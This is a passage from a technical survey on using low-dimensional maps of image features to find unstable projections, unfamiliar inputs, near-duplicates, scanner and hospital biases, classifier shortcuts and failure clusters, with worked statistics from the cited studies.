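$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - y\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

where $y$ is the image's position on the map to be copied and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For weak noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, the average squared displacement is approximately $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. The penalty therefore reduces almost exactly what the test measures, and Dennig and Keim say that the improvement was to be expected. Its size is still striking. The wrong-anchor error of the small network fell from 29.4% to 0.6%, and the regularized small network was more stable than the large one without the penalty in all four settings.

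The usual quality scores would not have revealed the problem. Trustworthiness, which is lower when a map shows false neighbours, was 0.859 for the small network without the penalty and 0.858 with it. The score uses only clean images, so it doesn't measure what happens when they change slightly. The penalty also reduced the small network's squared error in copying the UMAP map, from 0.83 to 0.68 on held-out digits.

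Dennig and Keim tested only one noise level per dataset and only fully connected networks, and their measures don't separate the network's instability from that of the layout it copies. They also used raw pixels as inputs. When an encoder comes first, the effect of noise in a photograph depends on how far the feature vector moves and how sharply the projector's output changes in that direction. A comparable test for learned features would alter the photographs and pass them through both the encoder and the projector.

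A stable projector is also no better at detecting unfamiliar images. Jacobian regularization keeps a slightly noisy image of a 3 near the original, but a photograph of a shoe can still land among the 3s.

### Measuring unfamiliarity separately

A new image's position on the map is unreliable evidence that it belongs there, so it helps to have a separate measure of how well it fits. In an early attempt at this, *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies* (2013) made a t-SNE map from recordings of male flies and placed recordings of females on it. For each new recording, it computed a re-embedding cost, which measures the mismatch between affinities in the data and on the map. The median cost was about 1% higher for females than for males (5.12 against 5.08 bits), which the paper takes as evidence that the map works for both sexes.

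This cost can reveal a recording whose neighbors are scattered over the map. It is less suited to detecting a recording that is far from all the others, because adding a constant to all the squared distances does not change affinities of this kind.

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, use reconstruction error instead. They train an autoencoder whose encoder $e$ has to reproduce a finished map almost exactly, while its decoder $d$ rebuilds the original input from the two map coordinates. The score of a new input is

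$$\ell(x) = \|x - d(e(x))\|^2$$

Unlike the autoencoder studies described earlier, Chang and colleagues build the layout from the training data alone, so their held-out data are new to it. They also discard any run in which the encoder fails to match the map closely, because the error could then come from the encoder rather than the map.

On MNIST, the digits with high errors tended to be ambiguous or badly written. They could lie right beside digits with low errors, so the score adds information that the position lacks. Chang and colleagues also found that the settings of the original map affect where new images go. When UMAP used only six neighbors per image, the training digits looked sharply separated, but some held-out digits landed far from their class. With 35 neighbors, those digits stayed close to their class. An isolated new point can therefore result from a poor map rather than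 an unusual image.

Their test of data drift used gene activity in macaque retina cells. They built the map from one animal's cells, then added new cells from the same animal and cells from a second one, without giving the network information about which animal each came from. The first animal's new cells fell into the expected places with low errors. The second animal's cells were displaced on the map and had higher errors, especially microglia and cells associated with blood vessels. A third animal gave similar results, and so did swapping the roles of the first two.

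Familiar inputs can also have high errors, because two coordinates can't preserve everything about them. In Chang and colleagues' mouse brain dataset, non-neuronal cells had high errors even though the map was trained on them. In the macaque test, they therefore compared each cell type in the second animal with the same type in the first. For images without labels, one could compare a new image with held-out images that land near it on the map. Chang and colleagues did not test drift on images, so it is unclear how well this would work with photographs.

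The score can also be computed without the map. One simple choice is the distance from a new image's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in a reference collection. Unlike t-SNE's affinities, this distance grows without limit as the vector moves away from the collection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more complete system for medical images. The system extracts features, measures how far they have drifted and applies statistical process control, a manufacturing technique that sets limits based on normal variation and raises an alarm when a measurement crosses them.

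Any such limit produces false alarms. If it lets through 99% of ordinary images and a batch contains 10,000 of them, it flags about 100. If the batch also contains ten unfamiliar images and the score catches them all, the user has to open about 110 images, of which only one in eleven is unfamiliar. Colouring the map's points by score shows whether the flagged images are scattered or concentrated in one region. A concentration would suggest a common cause, such as a new camera. Neither the score nor the map can show a difference that the encoder doesn't represent.

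## Duplicates, watermarks and other dataset artefacts

Some clusters on a map come from how people collected or processed the images rather than from what the images show. Common dataset artefacts of this kind include repeated photographs, watermarks and colour differences between scanners. A map can reveal them because images with the same artefact often have similar feature vectors. Finding out whether a classifier relies on the artefact takes a separate experiment on the classifier.

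### Near-duplicates on the CIFAR-10 map

On the left of the t-SimCNE map of CIFAR-10, some of the cars form a narrow, unusually dense stripe. When Böhm and colleagues zoomed in, they found 163 pictures that were slight variations of three photographs (a front view, a rear view and a side view of a car). Training pushes different images apart, which spreads an ordinary group of cars over some area, but the network can hardly separate inputs that are nearly the same, so near-duplicates end up close together on the map.

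The 163 pictures in the stripe come from the training and test sets together, whereas the 55 near-duplicate cars listed by an earlier search come only from the test set. The two counts are therefore not directly comparable, although Böhm and colleagues took their larger number as a sign that t-SimCNE is more sensitive than conventional ways of exploring a dataset. In the earlier search, *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) set out to count the test images that had a copy in the training set, because a network can get those right by memorising. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then went through the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The search also covered duplicates within the test set, but not within the training set.

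The test set holds one sixth of CIFAR-10, so if the 163 pictures were spread at random, about 27 of them would be test images. The earlier search could have counted only those. It may have found them all, along with about 28 other car duplicates outside the stripe. Comparing the published list with the pictures in the stripe would show whether it did, but Böhm and colleagues don't report doing so.

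Maps also show ordinary duplicates poorly. A photograph that occurs twice produces two points that nearly touch, which nobody would notice among 60,000. Barz and Denzler found that about 3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had a duplicate, yet Böhm and colleagues mention no duplicates on their CIFAR-100 map. The totals depend on what counts as a duplicate. Barz and Denzler included pairs of different but very similar pictures, and they cite another group's estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10.

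Test images that duplicate training images inflate test scores. A ResNet-110 made no errors on the duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% overall. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the collection that both datasets came from, the error rate across six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

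Memorisation may not explain the whole increase. The ResNet-110's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.51 points, or 51 more errors among 10,000 images, all of which must come from the roughly 325 replaced images. The network therefore got about 16% of the replacements wrong, three times its error rate on the rest of the test set. Either the replacements were harder than typical test images, or many of the remaining test images still had very similar images in the training set.

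### Ranking suspicious images without a map

Barz and Denzler found their duplicates by sorting distances, without drawing anything. SelfClean, a method from 2024, extends this idea to other problems. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, train a DINO encoder on the collection itself, without labels, and use cosine distances between the feature vectors to make three ranked lists:

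- **Near-duplicates.** The list contains all pairs of images, closest first. A near-duplicate here means another view of the same object, which is broader than a copy of the same photograph.
- **Off-topic images**, which someone included by mistake. Starting with every image on its own, the program repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. Images that join the rest late come first.
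- **Label errors.** For each image, the program finds the distance $m_{=}$ to the nearest image with the same label and the distance $m_{\neq}$ to the nearest image with a different label, and computes

$$s = \frac{m_{\neq}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\neq}^2}$$

An image gets a suspiciously low score of 0.1 if it is 0.1 away from the nearest image with a different label and 0.3 away from the nearest image with the same label. A person then checks each list from the top.

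Gröger and colleagues tested the lists by planting problems in three datasets at a rate of 5%. The table gives the average precision, which is high when the real problems are near the top of the list. Each cell shows the score of the better of the two strongest competing methods, followed by SelfClean's score.

| Planted problem | STL-10 (everyday photographs) | VinDr-BodyPartXR (X-rays) | DDI (skin photographs) |
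|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated X-rays | 7.0% / 55.1% | 25.7% / 53.3% | 68.0% / 100% |
| Strongly blurred images | 2.6% / 97.9% | 36.6% / 100% | 3.1% / 32.6% |
| Rotated, resized or blurred copies | 0.2% / 43.7% | under 0.1% / 0.4% | 0.2% / 50.8% |
| Copies with watermarks, rulers or collages | 20.1% / 48.0% | 22.5% / 16.8% | 19.4% / 48.2% |
| Random wrong labels | 41.6% / 54.2% | 79.0% / 88.1% | 11.0% / 13.5% |

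SelfClean usually did far better than the other methods, but it did badly on copied X-rays. In the test with rotated, resized or blurred copies, a real duplicate ranked above a randomly chosen other pair 98.5% of the time. But 16,000 images form almost 130 million pairs, so even a small share of false alarms far outnumbers the real duplicates. Gröger and colleagues suspect that the X-rays are so standardised that different patients look alike, and that the dataset already contained duplicates.

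The augmentations used to train the encoder affect the lists just as they affect a map. In a test on STL-10 with several kinds of planted problems, training without colour and size augmentations raised average precision for near-duplicates from 47% to 67%, but lowered it for off-topic images from 27% to 4%.

On real collections, Gröger and colleagues had people compare the top 50 entries of each list with 50 random ones, for three kinds of problem in four datasets. The top entries contained significantly more real problems in nine of the twelve comparisons. Using a fully automatic version, the researchers estimated that near-duplicates make up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs from two online atlases, and 3.9% of PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images. Removing the detected problems from the test portion of Fitzpatrick17k lowered a nearest-neighbor classifier's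 score by about four points. The researchers advise against deleting everything the program detects, because some of the listed images belong in the collection, such as photographs of a rare disease or repeated pictures of one patient.

A ranked list is clearly better than a map for finding duplicate pairs and single outliers, since a map shows hardly any duplicates and can hide outliers inside clusters. A map is more useful for artefacts that many images share. If the 163 car pictures divide about evenly among the three photographs, they form some 4,300 pairs, which would take up many pages of a list but appear on the map as a single stripe. SelfClean also looks only for off-topic, duplicated and mislabelled images, whereas a map can show two hundred photographs with the same watermark as a visible group. Gröger and colleagues compared SelfClean with other automatic methods, so it is unclear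 how well a person with a map would have found the same planted problems.

### Hospitals and scanners

Hospitals differ slightly in how they stain thin slices of tissue and scan the slides for pathology. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows images of the same tissue class from different hospitals side by side, and those from one hospital are markedly more purple than those from another. An encoder's features can reflect these differences as well as the biology.

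Pathology foundation models are encoders trained on very large numbers of slide images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that, in maps of their features, images clustered more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. To measure this without the map, the study introduced a robustness index, which compares how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space share its cancer type with how many share its medical centre. A value above one means that biology dominates, and only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above one. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could also predict the medical centre from the features with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the encoders.

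*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the silhouette score for the same purpose, with hospitals in place of classes, so a high score is a bad sign. It presents the scores alongside t-SNE plots coloured by hospital. Both measures use the original feature vectors, so the projection's distortions don't affect them.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 encoders on a later version of the index, and none was fully robust. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher. Researchers have since raised scores by training existing encoders further. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream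 performance* (2026), the index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every encoder tested, and the scores converged toward about 0.9. The features became only slightly worse at grouping images by class.

Hospitals may also treat different patients, so a cluster of slides from one hospital may reflect its patients rather than its stain or scanner. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) ruled out patient differences by scanning the same 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines. They made UMAP maps of the slides with five encoders. In four of the maps, the slides grouped by scanner rather than by specimen, while the map for the fifth encoder, UNI, showed no such grouping.

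They then trained classifiers on the features to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, and measured how much the prediction for one specimen changed from scanner to scanner. With $\sigma_m$ for the standard deviation of the outputs for specimen $m$, $\mu_m$ for their average and $M$ for the number of specimens, the coefficient of variation is

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}$$

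The ratio was 0.40 for UNI and between 0.32 and 0.45 for the other four, so UNI's clean map was misleading. H-Optimus-0 had the lowest value, although its map showed scanner groups. The exact values need some caution, because the ratio becomes very large when the average output is close to zero, which happens when the classifier is undecided. Still, the tissue was the same in every scan, so the changes in the predictions must come from the scanning.

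*SCORPION* (2025), which also uses scans of the same tissue from several machines, suggests one way a plot can hide such an effect. When the researchers plotted all the patches without pairing scans of the same tissue, the scanners overlapped substantially, and a viewer could have concluded that they hardly differed. An analysis that used the pairing separated them easily. Differences between pieces of tissue can be much larger than the shift a scanner adds, and comparing scans of the same piece removes those differences.

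### Clustering what a classifier looked at

Maps of features can show that the representation contains an artefact, but a classifier may ignore it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by which of their pixels influenced the classifier's decision.

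The example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. An older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, recognised horses well. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced its decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique mentioned earlier for tracing similarities back to pixels. It passes the classifier's output down one layer at a time by this rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

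Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the two units below get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the final heatmap splits the output among the pixels. For some horse photographs, most of the relevance lay in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

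Checking heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a whole dataset, so SpRAy sorts them:

1. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size.
2. It links similar heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ with a strength such as $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, much as t-SNE does with feature vectors.
3. It computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ holds the sum of each row. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. With weak links, four would be small, followed by a jump.
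4. It clusters the heatmaps using the first few eigenvectors as coordinates. t-SNE can then display the result.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse images. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the last two, it relied on the source tag; one group contained portrait images and the other landscape images.

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps before SpRAy, which is often credited with discovering it. SpRAy did uncover a different artefact, in a neural network trained on the same photographs. The network takes square inputs, so the program had padded the pictures at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but it stood out in SpRAy's clusters and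 a t-SNE plot.

### How well SpRAy finds a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on known shortcuts. They used five two-class datasets in which an irrelevant property, the confounder, correlated with the class. For four of them, they drew samples of 1,000 images. In the symmetric versions, the confounder matched the class in 98% of images, which left ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric versions, only one class was imbalanced, with ten exceptions. The fifth dataset, Follicles, was naturally imbalanced.

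The table shows how well SpRAy picked out the exceptions. "Correct" is the share of images assigned to a group that belonged in that group. Where there are two numbers, each is for one of the two classes.

| Dataset | Class | Confounder | Exceptions | Assigned by SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
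| Squares, asymmetric | Same | Same | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | Same | Same | 10 | no usable groups | |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | Blond or not | Gender | 10 per lopsided class | no usable groups | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy tissue or cancer | Hospital's colour cast | 10 and 10 | none and 11 | 73% in the second class |
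| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Same | Same | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy worked reliably only on Squares, a set of artificial pictures with a very simple confounder. The poor result for the watermark is surprising given the horse example, but may be partly because every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Ten exceptions may also be too few to form a group.

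On Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few images from one hospital. These images stood out more than the exceptions did, so Delzer and Bender couldn't find the colour cast. On CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures, which is fair for a test of whether SpRAy finds the intended confounder. But all the images with the bar in their sample showed healthy tissue, so the classifier may well have learned to use the bar too. They had no labels for the bar and did not test this.

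The groups in the table come from clusters that Delzer and Bender drew by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots of the heatmaps. Automatic clustering of the same data almost never gave usable groups. On one class of Squares, the hand-drawn clusters matched the true confounder almost perfectly. Of four standard clustering programs, DBSCAN came close and the other three did poorly, probably because one group was about fifty times larger than the other.

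UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it also tended to break the large group into pieces, which could make one strategy look like several. t-SNE gave smoother plots, often with images arranged gradually by the confounder's value, so the border between the groups was less clear. Neither was better overall, and Delzer and Bender recommend making several plots with different settings. The choice of network layer for the heatmaps mattered more than any other setting. For Squares, a middle layer worked better than a late one, but late layers were usually best for the more complicated images.

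Their success with hand-drawn clusters is not a blind test, because they knew which confounder to look for and tried many settings until it was visible in the plot. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same clusters.

### Testing whether a classifier uses an artefact

Editing the image gives the most direct evidence that a classifier relies on an artefact. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that they showed horses fell sharply. A neural network trained on the same photographs gave almost the same output as before, so the drop was probably not just from cutting something out of the picture. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". For the aeroplanes, changing the type of padding strongly affected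 the network's output.

A colour cast or a patient's gender is harder to edit without changing anything else, so one can instead test the classifier on images in which the artefact is no longer correlated with the class. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender's uncorrected classifier reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same imbalance as the training set, but only 55% on a balanced test set, little better than guessing. In the worst combination of class and hospital, it was right only 9% of the time. On CelebA Blond, where the confounder was more complex, average accuracy over the four groups was still 73%, so the network seems to have relied less on the confounder.

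A balanced test needs enough images of the rare combinations, and it works best when the groups differ only in the artefact. The black bar on Camelyon17 shows that a second artefact can accompany the first.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied the training data instead. They used six pathology encoders and four cancer datasets, each with two classes and slides from two hospitals. The number of training slides stayed the same, but hospital and class became more and more closely linked. Cramér's V measures this link:

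$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M \min(|Y| - 1, |H| - 1)}}$$

where $M$ is the number of slides, $|Y|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of classes and hospitals, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts depart from those expected without a link. With two equally large classes and hospitals, $V = 0.5$ means that 75% of one class comes from one hospital and 75% of the other class from the other. At $V = 1$, the hospital gives away the class. In the test set, $V$ was always 0, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would be right half the time.

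Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, and the drop was large for most encoders and datasets. The features had contained information about the hospital from the start, and the classifiers used it once it helped to predict the label. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole range of $V$ for one of the two types of classifier tested.

| Encoder | AI4SKIN (skin) | CAMELYON16 (breast) | TCGA-BRCA (breast) | TCGA-NSCLC (lung) |
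|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| UNI-2 | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| KAIKO | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

The robustness index and the silhouette score both ranked CONCH and KEEP as the encoders whose features were least dominated by the hospital, and KAIKO as the worst. The results on the two TCGA datasets fit that ranking well, but on CAMELYON16 KEEP came last, behind KAIKO. Because the score on these datasets combines general accuracy with resistance to the shortcut, KEEP may have been bad at finding metastases there. Either way, how strongly images group by hospital in feature space does not reliably predict how well a classifier will do.

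Carretero and colleagues also tried to correct for differences between hospitals in the features with ComBat, a standard method that estimates and removes each hospital's average shift and scale. The score fell in 34 of 48 cases and rose in 14. They suggest that the correction can remove information the classifier needs along with the hospital differences.

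## Groups of images on which a classifier fails

If a classifier recognises horses by a source tag in the corner of the image, it should make mistakes more often on horses without one. Another way to find shortcuts is therefore to look for something shared by the images a classifier gets wrong. A failure cluster, also called a blindspot or an error slice, is a group of images that share a describable feature and on which a model does markedly worse than on the rest. High average accuracy can hide a failure cluster. Suppose a classifier recognises 960 of 1,000 zebras, and 30 of its 40 errors are among the 50 zebras with people beside them. Its accuracy is 96% overall, 99% for zebras without people and 40% for zebras with people.

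If each image had a label for "person present", we could find out whether a classifier fails more often on images with people by comparing error rates. Most collections have no such labels, and nobody can list in advance everything that might cause a network to make errors. On a map, a cluster of images on which the classifier fails may still appear as a patch of low confidence.

### PlaneSpot

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, turned this idea into an automatic method, PlaneSpot. It works on one class at a time:

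1. It passes every image of the class through the classifier and records two things: the feature vector from the second-to-last layer, and the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
2. It trains scvis, the variational autoencoder with a t-SNE term described earlier, on these vectors. Each image gets two coordinates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. It adds the confidence $h_i$, multiplied by a weight $w$, as a third coordinate, so that image $i$ becomes the point $(s_{i1}, s_{i2}, w h_i)$.
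4. It fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a number of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter, sets the number of clouds. Each cloud is a cluster.
5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

The ranking favours clusters that have both many errors and a high error rate. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A cluster of 200 images with 30 errors scores 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, and a cluster of three images that are all misclassified scores 3.

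Plumb and colleagues set $w$ to 0.025, so confidence can shift a point by at most a fortieth of the map's width. This small shift can still affect the clustering, because a Gaussian mixture can fit a separate width along each axis.

### A test with planted failures

Scoring such a method requires knowing a network's true failures, which are unknown for an ordinary network. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and words in varying colours, sizes and textures. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks to decide whether a picture contains a square. For each network they chose one to three groups, such as pictures that combine a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text, and gave every training picture in those groups the wrong label. The trained networks classified about 99% of the other pictures correctly,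 but almost none of the pictures in the chosen groups.

Write $\Psi$ for a planted group and $\hat\Psi_k$ for the $k$-th group that a method returns. The returned group belongs to the planted one if

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi_k \cap \Psi|}{|\hat\Psi_k|} \geq \lambda_p$$

The method discovers $\Psi$ if the returned groups that belong to $\Psi$ together contain at least a share $\lambda_r$ of the images in $\Psi$. Both thresholds were 0.8 for the synthetic images. The discovery rate is the share of a network's planted groups that the method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted group.

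Suppose a planted group has 100 images and a method returns two groups of 50, of which 45 and 40 images come from the planted group. Both returned groups belong to the planted group and together contain 85% of its images, so the method has discovered it. If only 35 images in the second group came from the planted group, the second group would no longer belong. Only the first group would then count towards coverage, which would drop to 45%, and the method would not have discovered the planted group.

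Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with three earlier methods. Spotlight searches the network's features for dense regions of high error, Domino clusters CLIP features together with labels and predictions, and Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a separately trained network. Each could return ten groups.

They repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a collection with detailed object labels, where the planted failures were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. Mislabelling did not always work on photographs, and only 65 of 90 networks learned all their planted failures. They kept those 65 networks and lowered both thresholds to 0.5. A smaller test used kinds of bird from OpenImages, another collection, with $\lambda_p = 0.5$ and $\lambda_r = 0.3$.

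| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

PlaneSpot came first in every column, but it missed more than half of the planted failures in COCO even with the looser thresholds. Its lead over Domino on photographs is also uncertain, since each of those rates has a standard error of about 0.05. All four methods did worse when a network had several failures instead of one, which suggests that benchmarks with a single planted failure overstate how well these methods work.

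The map explains only part of the lead over Domino on synthetic pictures. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues gave it the network's own features instead of CLIP's. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, so its features probably suit photographs better than coloured squares.

The way the failures were planted may also help methods that use the network's own features. To answer wrongly on orange striped squares and correctly on all others, a network has to tell the two apart, so its features should separate them well. Many natural failures could instead arise because the network does not register the relevant difference. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted and natural failures differ, though they did try gentler ways of planting them on 50 networks. Mislabelling a random 30% of a group's pictures produced all the intended failures in only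 five networks, and leaving the group out of the training set produced them in none.

### Why two dimensions were enough

Reducing 512 numbers to two discards information, which could make a method that clusters on the map perform worse. Plumb and colleagues tested this by changing only how PlaneSpot reduces the features.

| Reduction | Discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|
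| scvis, 2 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| scvis, 4 dimensions | 0.86 | not run |
| scvis, 8 dimensions | 0.66 | not run |
| scvis, 16 dimensions | 0.53 | not run |
| t-SNE, 2 dimensions | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| PCA, 2 dimensions | 0.70 | 0.33 |

scvis and t-SNE were equally good. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis because it runs faster on large collections. PCA was worse on both kinds of image, which fits its habit of showing only the properties with the most variation.

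Sixteen dimensions keep more information than two, so the drop to 0.53 probably comes from the clustering step. A freely shaped Gaussian has nine parameters in three dimensions (two for the map and one for confidence) and 170 in seventeen. The information criterion penalises each parameter, which may lead to fewer, larger clusters. Confidence is also only one of seventeen coordinates, and the weight had been tuned for three. The result therefore supports using two dimensions with this clustering method, but it does not show that sixteen dimensions contain less evidence of failure.

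The confidence coordinate mattered as much as the choice of map. On the 20 networks used for tuning, setting its weight to zero cut the discovery rate from 0.95 to 0.57. Position on the map alone often did not separate a planted failure from its surroundings, even though the network behaved so differently on the two.

PlaneSpot missed most of the undiscovered groups because it merged them with others. On average, 57% of the images in an undiscovered group were in a cluster that combined several planted failures, and 42% were in a cluster with too many ordinary images. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps of the ten networks with the most merging. In eight, the planted groups were easy to tell apart by eye, so the map had kept them separate and the clustering had joined them. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, and someone without that knowledge might have drawn the borders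 differently.

### The tench and the tiger cat

Plumb and colleagues also examined maps of ordinarily trained networks. They ran scvis on the training images of one class, coloured each point by the network's confidence, and looked at the images in regions where confidence was low.

One class was the tench, a freshwater fish. An earlier study had found that an ImageNet network recognised tench partly by the hands holding them, which implies that it should do worse on tench without people. But the map showed about the same confidence for tench in a net as for tench in someone's hands, and the low-confidence images were of fish photographed under water.

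A pattern in the training images could be a coincidence, so the researchers collected new photographs from Google Images, 40 each of held, netted and underwater fish. The network recognised all 40 held fish, 39 netted fish (98%) and 35 underwater fish (88%). The result for netted fish is evidence against the broader explanation, because the network did well even though nobody was holding them.

The evidence for the underwater explanation is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it rests on five errors among 80 photographs. If underwater fish were no harder to classify than held ones, all five errors would be on underwater photographs about 3% of the time. Underwater fish probably are harder, but with only 40 underwater photographs, the true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

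The developers of Barlow had reported that a network did worse on tiger cats when the picture was not a close-up of the face. This raised the error rate more than any other failure they listed, but Plumb and colleagues could not find it on their map. They saw a different weak group, grey tiger cats indoors, and some mislabelled images. Perhaps coat colour and setting determined the layout, spreading pictures without a close-up over all the regions. This would match the finding of Lampinen and colleagues that a few easy properties can dominate a representation, but nobody tested this explanation for the tiger cats.

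Other known failures did appear, in various shapes:

- **Neckties.** COCO images of ties without people had low confidence, but they formed several separate groups, including cats wearing ties. A viewer has to combine the groups to reach the general description.
- **Frisbees.** Frisbees without dogs or people were scattered outliers, which a clustering program would hardly return as one group.
- **Baseball gloves.** Black-and-white team photographs formed a small cluster that the earlier study had not mentioned.
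- **Cups.** The network did badly on cups in sports stadiums. It may rely on dining tables to recognise cups, or the cups may shrink to a few pixels when the program resizes the photograph.
- **Libraries.** Confidence was low for images with a single bookshelf. ImageNet has a separate class for bookcases, so the labels may be at fault rather than the network.

In the last two cases, the map shows where the network has low confidence but not why. A developer who blamed the missing dining tables might collect new photographs of cups when the network needed a higher image resolution instead.

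### Whether people describe the failures correctly

A list of clusters is of little use until someone can explain why the classifier fails on the images in them. A developer who wrongly concludes that a detector misses stop signs because of snow, for example, may waste money on collecting new photographs for a whole winter.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often such conclusions are right. They trained a network on COCO without planting any failures and chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each kind, they produced four groups of images with PlaneSpot, four with Domino and four by drawing misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 groups, 20 images at a time, and for each group wrote one description of where the network fails. This gave 180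 descriptions, three per group.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to search the images of that class for matches, then inspected the results by hand and kept up to 40. They called a description correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matches than on a comparison sample of the class. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 descriptions.

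| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Students found the PlaneSpot and Domino groups much easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino's groups led to a statistically significant increase in correct descriptions. About half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups counted as wrong.

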